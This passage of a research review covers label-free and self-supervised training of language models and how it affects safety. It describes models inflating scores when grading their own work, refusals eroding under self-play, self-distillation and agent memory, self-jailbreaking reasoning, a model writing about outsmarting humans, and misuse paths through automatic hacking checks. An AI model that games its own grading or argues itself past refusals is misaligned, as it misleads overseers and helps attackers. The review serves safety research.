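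Their more realistic test used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands, written mostly by GPT-4o mini. In some sequences the model only did an assigned task, and in others it also downloaded and ran dummy malware. Methods were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence as safer than a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. The same probe scored 0.67 on the smaller model.

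A score of 0.75 is not much use when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, a reviewer working down the list from the most suspicious would see, on average, about 2,475 safe sequences before reaching any given malicious one. At 0.87, the reviewer would still see about 1,290. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports in its summary that label-free methods already did poorly on balanced data because of salient features such as answer length, so imbalance was not the only cause.

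The third difficulty is a question with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and opinions something in between. If $G$ is the set of scores on mathematics and $P$ the set on politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, their measure of relative confidence is

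$$\frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if every opinion gets the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some that separated right from wrong mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8. If the averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means the opinion scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematics scores. CCS failed because it learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A probe did well when trained on correct labels and a target of one half for opinions, so the model's activations did contain the distinction that the other methods missed.

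### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to fix these methods. The first, *ensembling*, combines 128 or 256 probes in the hope that some track the truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. One version weights each probe by whether it agrees with the others. The second fix adds easy labelled tasks, either by training a single probe on both kinds of data or by weighting the probes in an ensemble by their performance on the easy task. With the published settings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on number comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

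Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that did not favour political leaning on LIAR when the target was accuracy. They failed to separate explicitness from toxicity in the news comments, where bootstrapping did best. The easy-to-hard probe did best on malicious commands, but only with the larger model. No method was reliable across all three difficulties, and the best method changed with the dataset, so a developer without labels would not know which one to pick.

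### How much weight the failures can bear

The researchers built these datasets to be hard, and they acknowledge that some are unrealistic, especially the mixture of school mathematics and political opinion. They didn't test fine-tuning. The Llama models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a model that reasons before answering might find it easier to ignore a professor's opinion. The results therefore don't establish how often a current model would learn the wrong concept, but they do show that success on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that a model will learn the right one.

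The earlier successes came from unusually clean data. Shrivastava and colleagues re-examined the datasets on which ICM had worked nearly as well as correct labels, and they describe the conditions as idealised, with two roughly balanced classes, no feature more salient than the truth, and an answer to every question. Very crude methods also did well on these datasets. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of using correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 and 13 points over a prompt with no examples.

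For TruthfulQA, ICM's consistency rule used information about which answers to a question shared the same correct label. If the model could easily tell that one answer was false, the rule could force the correct label onto others the model was unsure about. Some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA may therefore come from information about the correct labels, a form of external feedback that the method was supposed to do without.

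Shrivastava and colleagues also trained on the full GSM8K and Alpaca datasets, which have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Correct labels then gave about 10 points more accuracy, while the simple label-free methods gained less or collapsed. They didn't test ICM on these larger datasets. ICM's near-tie with correct labels therefore comes from small training sets, which makes it weaker evidence that these methods have little left to gain.

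Wen and colleagues' own results suggest the same for difficult material. On two challenging test sets, most of their Claude-based reward models scored close to chance. Only one, trained on 5,000 human labels, did clearly better, at 66%.

### When a model grades its own work

A model can also learn the wrong concept of quality. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays. Each model acted as both author and judge over five rounds, following the same written rubric in both roles. Three human annotators with a background in the humanities also scored each essay on that rubric.

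With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. In one published example, the judge raised its score for detail from 5 to 8 after a rewrite that mostly rephrased existing sentences. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

Training did not cause the inflated scores, because the model's parameters never changed. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, shown one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. Pan and colleagues think that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human ratings of its essays were rising by the end.

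Training makes the effect much larger. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K to prefer whichever of its own answers it had judged correct. The share it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou measured accuracy with an answer key instead of human ratings, so differences of taste could not affect the result. The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of them, even though all three had to agree.

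Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it must be small when the model is usually right. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time on a related test, and the gap was under 9 points. There was no gap on TruthfulQA. These results are reassuring for easy tasks, but are less so for the hard tasks these methods are meant for.

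One fix that needed no answer key was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the given one. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute. A judge that truly works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share it accepts can't exceed its own error rate. That limit was 7% here, because the model could solve 93% of the problems by reasoning. On a task where the model is wrong 60% of the time, the limit would guarantee very little. On programming problems, the change made the smallest judge's inflation slightly worse.

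Evidence from current models is more encouraging. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, wrote, graded and revised whole data science projects. Models scored their own final work about 9 points higher than other models scored it. But the average score across all writer-grader pairs rose from 59% to 76% after two revisions, and more of the projects ran without errors. The writers could execute their code and received a report on what had failed, so this loop had external feedback. It also involved no training, so it put less pressure on the judge than Zhou's loop did.

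### Failures that nobody sees

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), supplying correct answers for as few as 1% of the prompts stopped self-evaluated training from collapsing. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) that training helps when a model's scores agree often enough with an outside judge's, and does harm when agreement falls below a threshold that depends on the model and the task. Keeping the model's own judge fixed while the rest of the model trained largely stopped the errors from compounding. But a developer needs the outside judge to tell whether a model is above the threshold.

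Shrivastava and colleagues had this problem when they tried to reproduce ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had finished labelling 256 examples. They did not report the peak as the result because finding it required the correct labels.

Models may not question their own results. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and recorded why each change was an improvement. No model mentioned in any of the 631 records that an apparent gain might be noise, and none repeated a test to find out. Canavan and colleagues are most worried about uses such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A detector that had learned the wrong concept could pass every benchmark with known answers, and its first visible error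 might be catastrophic.

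## Experiments on what happens to safety behaviour

A model that learns the right concept can still change in ways its developers did not intend. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on an unrelated subject can make them refuse less often. To check, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests before and after this later training, and usually have a second model judge the replies. The *compliance rate* is the share of requests the model carries out. Some benchmarks instead use a *safe rate*, the share of replies that the judge rates as harmless.

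### Self-play on coding tasks

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean unintended harm caused by a system's attempts to improve itself. They compared the Absolute Zero models with the Qwen models from which they were trained. Absolute Zero models choose their own training tasks, but a code executor checks their answers, so the comparison does not directly test training without outside checks.

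All figures in the table are percentages before and after self-play. The figures for the first three benchmarks are safe rates, and those for RedCode-Gen are the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused. Shao and colleagues ran RedCode-Gen only on the coding models.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 to 59.5 | 59.0 to 56.3 | 75.4 to 69.2 | |
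| General, 14 billion | 64.8 to 57.0 | 70.3 to 58.7 | 78.2 to 70.8 | |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 to 63.5 | 70.0 to 59.3 | 82.1 to 72.7 | 31.3 to 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 to 60.8 | 55.3 to 45.0 | 73.4 to 67.7 | 32.5 to 5.0 |

All 14 comparisons show a decline, which ranges from about 3 to 12 percentage points on the three general benchmarks. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen to refusing one.

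These models had little safety behaviour to lose. Before self-play, they had no instruction training and already gave harmful answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests. A response can also be rated safe because the model tried to help and failed, so some of the decline may reflect greater skill. This is less of a problem with RedCode-Gen, which counts only clear refusals and gives useless code a different score. Shao and colleagues also found a decline in safety in a version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had instruction training, after it trained on automatically generated planning tasks.

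To see when the change happens, they reran Absolute Zero on the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The smoothed scores fell gradually throughout the run. Afterwards, a short round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of responses from an outside dataset of human preferences raised the general 7-billion-parameter model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

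SEAgent is a computer-use agent that operates ordinary desktop software and practises on tasks that a second component makes harder as the agent improves. Shao and colleagues gave it 140 risky tasks before and after this training, and the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one task, a user wanted to insert a horrifying picture into a normal video to frighten viewers on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained one opened an image editor and started work. The unsafe share rose from 18% to 71% on tasks involving phishing websites but fell from 44% to 13% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. Each category had only about 14 tasks, so the overall rise is better evidence than the change in any single category.

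### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues had seen a different warning sign while using Absolute Zero to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At step 132, the model planned a new puzzle around an absurdly convoluted Python function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They mention several worrying outputs of this kind, show one, and conclude that the method still needs oversight.

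The instructions account for much of the wording. Zhao and colleagues asked the model for a difficult problem to give to a "test subject", described it as an "I.Q. test", and gave the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solved, so talk of outsmarting someone is unsurprising. The contempt for "less intelligent humans" is harder to explain, but language models write many strange sentences, and one of them can't show that training created a goal. To show that, researchers would need to count such remarks in large samples from this model, from the original Llama model under the same instructions, and from a model trained on human-written tasks. Zhao and colleagues published no such counts.

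In an online forum discussion, *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM*, one commenter described a more specific danger. A proposer rewarded for hard tasks might start to set tasks that are hard because the solver treats them as unethical. Training would then reduce the solver's reluctance to do such tasks, and this change might spread to other subjects. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from self-play with the 7-billion-parameter coding model and found only ordinary coding material, so the commenter's mechanism probably does not explain why that model became less safe.

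### Self-distillation with a harmless hint

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found a much larger loss of refusals in a simpler loop. *Self-distillation* trains a model to give, without a hint, the response it would have given with one. If the hint is useful feedback on a task, the model can keep the benefit after the hint is removed.

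The same model plays both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the hint. Let $x$ be the request, $f$ the hint, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before word $t$. In the version that had the largest effect, the teacher writes an answer $y$, and training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, f)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

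At each word, the loss measures how far the student's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ are from the teacher's probabilities $\pi$, which stay fixed during the update. Researchers call this version *off-policy* because the student learns from answers it did not write. In the *on-policy* version, the student writes the answer, the teacher only supplies the target probabilities, and the loss takes the divergence in the opposite direction.

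The procedure becomes recursive when each updated model serves as the next teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, theft, hacking and self-harm. The models at first refused all of them or gave a safe answer. The off-policy loop then ran as follows:

1. Add a harmless hint, such as the single word "Excellent", to one of the requests.
2. Let the current model answer the request with the hint in view.
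3. Update the model once, so that it becomes more likely to give that answer without the hint.
4. Move to the next request with the updated model, and go through the list several times.

They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that did not include the training requests. Compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. Qwen3 reached 97% after six passes through the list, or 120 updates on one answer each. The hint "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the requests, raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. The on-policy version was slower and had a weaker effect. Compliance reached 47% to 57% after training with "Excellent", though the owl hint raised Qwen3's compliance to 73%. A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful each reply is, showed the same pattern.

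Adding either hint to the prompt, without any training, did not make the original models comply more often. As a control, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the loop with the hint "Do not help with my request". Compliance fell or stayed about the same, so recursive self-distillation does not always stop models from refusing, and its effect depends on the hint's content.

In another experiment, comments from a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen model, replaced the fixed hint. The user was either an enthusiastic learner or someone who valued practical answers, and both personas had instructions to accept refusals without pushing for more. In the on-policy version, the user thanked the model for its clear and firm response after a refusal. Compliance on SORRY-Bench still rose from 31% to as much as 55% on-policy and 64% off-policy. But the on-policy user also had instructions to praise every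 answer, so once the model began to comply, the user praised that too.

#### A possible explanation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the hint slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of a reply, and that each round adds to the change. They compared the trained models with the originals word by word and found that the differences were concentrated at the start of the reply. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects those words.

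Recursion could magnify the change. Suppose a model starts 95% of its replies to harmful requests with a stock apology, and the hint multiplies the odds of any other opening by 1.5. Once the student matches the teacher, other openings rise from 5% to 7.3% of replies. They stay at that level if the teacher never changes, but if each student becomes the next teacher, the hint raises the odds again every round, and other openings reach 75% after ten rounds.

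Replies with the new openings could still be refusals at first, which would fit the finding that the hints did not raise compliance before training. But if safety training acts mostly on the first few words, a reply that begins differently could more easily become a harmful answer. The hint "Do not help with my request" makes the usual refusal openings more likely, so repetition would strengthen them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not worked out which hints are dangerous.

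The effect also grew with model size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the off-policy loop and "Excellent". Compliance fell in the smallest model, which was already fairly compliant, and rose by 64 points in the largest. The 14-billion-parameter model had gained 66 points in the main experiment, so compliance on SORRY-Bench is probably too close to its ceiling to show further growth. The researchers think larger models react more strongly to text in the prompt, which gives the loop a larger shift to amplify. If so, the problem would not go away by itself as models improve.

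#### How far the result reaches

The headline figures describe the worst usable point in each run. Training for too long makes the models repeat themselves or write nonsense, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded any version that did this more than 5% of the time. From the rest, they chose the training epoch with the highest combined misalignment score on separate validation questions. This is a fair way to show that a failure can occur, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point might see less misalignment.

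The effect also depends on the training prompts. In early tests with randomly generated harmless prompts, the loop did not make the models misaligned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then used answers from an already misaligned model to calculate which harmless prompts would push the original model towards such answers. Training only on those prompts raised SORRY-Bench compliance to as much as 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4, but StrongREJECT scores rose far less, to at most 24%. A developer would be unlikely to assemble such a set of prompts by accident.

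Harmless prompts do not reliably protect against this, however. With a mixture of 15 random harmless prompts and five harmful ones, the off-policy loop still raised compliance to 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4. The on-policy loop cut Qwen3's compliance to 14% with the same mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained the models on the 20 harmless prompts they had calculated to be safest. Qwen3 became slightly less compliant, but Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy.

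None of these loops made the models more capable. Scores on grade-school mathematics and on following instructions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss of refusals. The lack of improvement also means that the experiment did not test self-distillation as developers would use it, with informative hints and tasks they want the model to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether safety would erode under those conditions. Qiu and colleagues' theory of coherence gives a reason for concern because it predicts that a small flaw in a model's dispositions can grow under repeated optimisation without a fall in accuracy.

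#### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The owl hint alludes to *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal and to make cat puns. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in some small open models. Reading the training data would not have revealed the trait, which matters whenever a model learns from text written by another copy of itself.

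Unlike subliminal learning, progressive misalignment does not start with a teacher that already has the trait. The harmful behaviour in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models developed during the loop. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA cannot explain progressive misalignment, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated all of their models' parameters.

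### Agents whose parameters never change

Refusal rates can also fall without any training. Shao and colleagues studied a coding agent that uses Qwen3-Coder-480B and keeps notes on its work. Over three rounds on 50 software repair problems, the agent wrote down strategies based on its experience. With these notes in the prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests, it neither refused nor produced working malicious code.

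This fall is larger than the one in the Absolute Zero models, and it began from a model that refused almost everything. But it is evidence about agents with memory rather than self-training, because the model's parameters stayed the same. Deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour, and developers can read the notes, whereas a change in parameters is hard to inspect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%.

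In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Absolute Zero team) looked for the cause of safety declines in self-evolving agents. They let agents collect experience on harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven models they tested completed harmful tasks more often with this experience. With notes collected during use, GPT-4o's completion rate on harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 22%.

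Prompt length alone can affect a model, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude, almost the same as without notes, so the content of the notes was responsible for the change. The researchers read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the notes mostly contained steps for completing tasks, with nothing on when to stop. Retrieving more notes made the problem worse.

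Some of the increase in unsafe behaviour occurred because the agents got better at completing tasks. In 39% of the household cases where Claude became unsafe, the notes mainly fixed the format of its output, which had previously kept it from completing the task. Notes about refusing harmful tasks limited the increase, but they also made the agents refuse more harmless tasks.

### Whether self-supervision is to blame

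Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the data is harmless. A drop in safety after self-training may therefore have little to do with the lack of external feedback. One commenter in the forum discussion of Absolute Zero made a similar point about reinforcement learning, arguing that the trouble comes from learning from a reward instead of from human data, whether or not the model controls its own training.

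*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) strongly supports this objection. The paper tested open models before and after extra training in mathematical, scientific or coding reasoning. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT before this training, and with between 60% and 95% afterwards. Some learned by imitating worked solutions and others only by reinforcement learning, and several trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Models can therefore stop refusing most harmful requests even when they receive plenty of external feedback.

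In 20% to 60% of the successful requests, the model's reasoning included a justification for not refusing, which Yong and Bach call *self-jailbreaking*. One model identified a request for help with credit card theft as a problem, then assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user had not said so. When Yong and Bach asked the models directly whether the requests were unsafe, they answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time, so they could still recognise harmful requests.

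To find out why, Yong and Bach measured the internal activations of one of these models, s1.1-7B. Reasoning training had made the model more compliant in general. The activations also indicated that, after each self-jailbreaking sentence, the model represented the request as less harmful. Artificially strengthening this representation of harm restored refusals. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data also restored them, raising the refusal rate above 95% without reducing reasoning performance.

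Comparing a model before and after training cannot settle the objection, because any training might have caused the same drop. Two experiments went further by changing the training procedure while keeping some of the data the same.

Shao and colleagues collected the correctly solved problems from a self-play run and used them for ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter coding model's safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with self-play and to 52.25% with fine-tuning. Self-play lowered the rate less, which suggests that intensive training on a narrow subject causes most of the decline. But the model wrote the data in both cases, so the test did not show whether human-written problems would have been safer.

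Abdel Sadek and colleagues got the opposite result. When they fine-tuned the original models on the 20 safe answers that the first teacher had given, compliance fell slightly, as expected, because training on refusals is close to ordinary safety training. In a more informative test, they kept the self-distillation loss and the hint "Excellent" but froze the teacher in its original state, and compliance did not rise. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not fully explain the failure in this case, since it appeared only when the updated model became its own teacher.

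Freezing the teacher stopped it from drifting, but also meant that it kept supplying the same 20 safe answers, whereas the recursive loop writes new ones each time. Once some of the new answers comply with harmful requests, the model is training on harmful text, which other research has shown to be damaging. A run that discarded every unsafe answer before the update could separate the two effects. If compliance with harmful requests still rose, the drift in word probabilities would be enough to cause the failure. If it did not, a simple filter might prevent the failure.

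None of these studies isolates the effect of self-supervision on safety. Absolute Zero has a code executor, the models in Yong and Bach's study learned mostly from outside material, and the fixed-hint loop has no outside signal but did not make the models more capable. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train copies of one safety-trained model on the same questions, one using its own majority votes, another using the answer key and a third using human-written solutions. They would then need to compare refusals at the same level of accuracy, so that greater skill could not explain any difference. The existing evidence supports blaming the recursive step in self-distillation, but it does not show that majority voting or coherence optimisation is worse for safety than training on correct answers.

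### When self-generated data makes models safer

Developers have used distillation to improve safety for years. In 2021, Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave as though it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Meta used a similar step in the safety training of Llama 2. In both cases the hint described the behaviour the developers wanted, unlike "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The same procedure can therefore strengthen or weaken refusals, depending on what it distils. However, self-distillation from user interactions did little to improve alignment in a study by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

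*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reasoning model can supply most of its own safety training. A frozen copy of the model, nudged towards refusing, writes out its safety reasoning. An external classifier removes unsafe examples, and the model trains on the rest. Qwen3 models and reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became substantially safer and kept competitive reasoning scores.

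The procedure avoids both suspected causes of progressive misalignment, since the teacher never changes and the classifier removes unsafe text unless it makes a mistake. It also depends on external feedback. The classifier limits the quality of the data, and the model must have learned from earlier safety training what to refuse. *ThinkSafe* may not work on a pretrained model without such training. Lee, Park and colleagues tested it only on single requests, not on agents or long conversations.

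Wen and colleagues used ICM to train an assistant on Claude's own labels, and it scored higher on safety than its counterpart trained on human labels. This is the best evidence so far that removing human labels need not make a large commercial model less safe. But Claude's labels covered harmlessness, so safety was part of what the training rewarded. The ICM result does not show what would happen to refusals in a loop that rewards only agreement on mathematics problems.

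## Whether these methods make misuse easier

A model that has stopped refusing is useful to an attacker only if it is also good at the task. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI considered what an attacker would need to improve it. The model has *open weights*, which means that anyone can download and retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build such a model from scratch.

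| What a misuser needs | Do feedback-free methods remove the need? |
|---|---|
| A model they can retrain | No, but open-weight models already meet it |
| Computing power and engineering skill | No, and sampling many answers per question adds to the cost |
| Relevant knowledge in the model | No, because a closed loop adds no facts |
| Labelled examples, or experts to write them | Mostly, though someone or something still has to supply the questions |
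| A stronger model to imitate, whose provider may refuse or notice | Yes, but the misuser also loses what that model knows |
| A way to check results | Only during training, since the misuser still can't tell whether the finished model is right |

These methods most clearly save an attacker the cost of labels. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of over $200,000 for WMDP, a collection of documents and test questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. That is about a fifth of $1 million, so an attacker who can spend $1 million or more on computing can probably afford labels too. But experts may refuse to help, or report whoever asked them, and a method that needs only questions avoids that risk.

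Imitating a stronger model carries a similar risk of exposure, because the stronger model's provider can block or monitor requests about attacks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is much weaker at hacking than the leading US models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that imitation may explain the gap. If K3 learned partly from models that declined to demonstrate hacking, it would not have learned that skill from them. This is speculation, but it fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a small model gained far more from a larger model's solutions than from its own majority-vote answers.

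### Bringing out existing skills

A model may be more capable at a harmful task than its ordinary answers show. Internal coherence maximisation did as well as using correct labels on several judging tasks, including guessing a blogger's gender, which could help someone profile people.

Tests on more dangerous tasks suggest that an attacker would gain less. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge many times and took the most common answer to each question, but adding more votes did not improve the score. Training on majority votes mostly teaches a model to give the most common answer on the first try, so it would have taught gpt-oss little here. In hacking challenges, they let the model propose several next steps and choose the one it judged best, which raised its score by at most four percentage points.

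These tests covered only one model, which OpenAI had already trained heavily, and did not include self-training. A model with more unused ability might gain more, but an attacker would still have trouble knowing when to trust it. Wang and colleagues show that extra votes make a consistent error look more certain, and someone without the expertise to label the answers can't spot that error either.

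### Losing refusals by accident

Harmless self-training can weaken a model's refusals, as Shao and colleagues found in the Absolute Zero models and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in self-distillation loops. This hardly matters to a skilled attacker with open weights, who can remove refusals directly. When Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly 0% and its general capabilities were unharmed. Others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

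Accidental loss of refusals matters more for people who can't retrain a model themselves. For example, a company might self-train its public chatbot to write better code without testing its refusals again. If training has weakened those refusals, anyone using the chatbot can get help that it would previously have refused to give.

Whether refusals weaken may depend on the model's initial behaviour. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added jailbreak prompts, requests designed to get round safety training, to a majority-vote loop. Models that mostly refused these prompts came to refuse more, while harmful answers became more common where they were already dominant. The shift towards refusal was much stronger, which the paper attributes to refusals giving the vote a clearer signal. An attacker therefore can't rely on majority voting to weaken the refusals of a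 model that usually refuses. But a system that keeps learning from its users' questions could become less safe if it already tends to comply and attackers send it many jailbreak prompts.

Evidence is mixed on whether models keep their refusals when trained with outside checks. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without weakening safety. But Yong and Bach found that models refused far less often after reasoning training, including models trained only by reinforcement learning.

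### Learning new skills from automatic checks

The limit on closed loops doesn't apply when something outside the model checks its answers, and software offers many such checks. An attempt to exploit a flaw in a test program either works or fails, and a computer can quickly report which. A model can try again thousands of times on an isolated machine without anyone noticing. *Capture-the-flag* competitions already use this kind of check. Players exploit a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, and finding it proves they succeeded.

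Most of biology has no quick, automatic way to check a model's work. A laboratory procedure can take days or weeks, needs materials and trained staff, and may fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. Computer simulations cover some steps, but a model trained against a simulation can learn to exploit its errors. Written tests measure only part of the skill. Even after Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on specialised biology data, it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

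Published results in cybersecurity show that models can learn from automatic checks, though the gains vary. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) built an environment with hundreds of verified capture-the-flag challenges. Models trained on recorded attempts at these challenges had the best results of any open-weight models at the time on more than 300 tasks from three benchmarks. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose so little that the difference could have been chance. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

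That explanation suggests that better general agents would also be better hackers, and Moonshot's experience with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, supports this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

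Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. A developer with an automatic way to check solutions could improve the model by picking out the rare successes and training on them. A majority vote would miss these successes because they are rare.

CTF-Dojo and OpenAI's experiment both used ready-made challenges, so neither shows that a model can design its own useful hacking curriculum. A system like Absolute Zero, which invents its own programming tasks, might remove the need for ready-made challenges. Researchers are already working on related systems. For example, *SelfOp* (2026) presents an optimisation algorithm for self-improving security agents.

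Self-play can also be used to make models safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker rewrites requests to get past a defender, and both learn from the contest. Some of the original requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. However, the training also produces a practised attacker, which its developers would have to keep secure.

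### Whether removing dangerous material still protects

If training on its own answers can't add facts to a model, a model that never learned dangerous facts should still lack them after any amount of such training. O'Brien and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with documents related to biological threats removed. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models showed far less knowledge of the target subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated ones.

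The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on Wikipedia text, but the models' scores on the dangerous material did not change. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects after it has learned about them. Harmless training can therefore recover knowledge that developers have only suppressed. Self-training might do the same, but it should not recover knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues did not run a self-training loop to test this.

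Filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power was not the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think the bottleneck may be high-quality data. Feedback-free methods can't supply that data because they replace labels, not the facts that a filtered model lacks.

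When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, filtered models used it well, so an attacker who already has the right documents can get around the filter. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for dispositions, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

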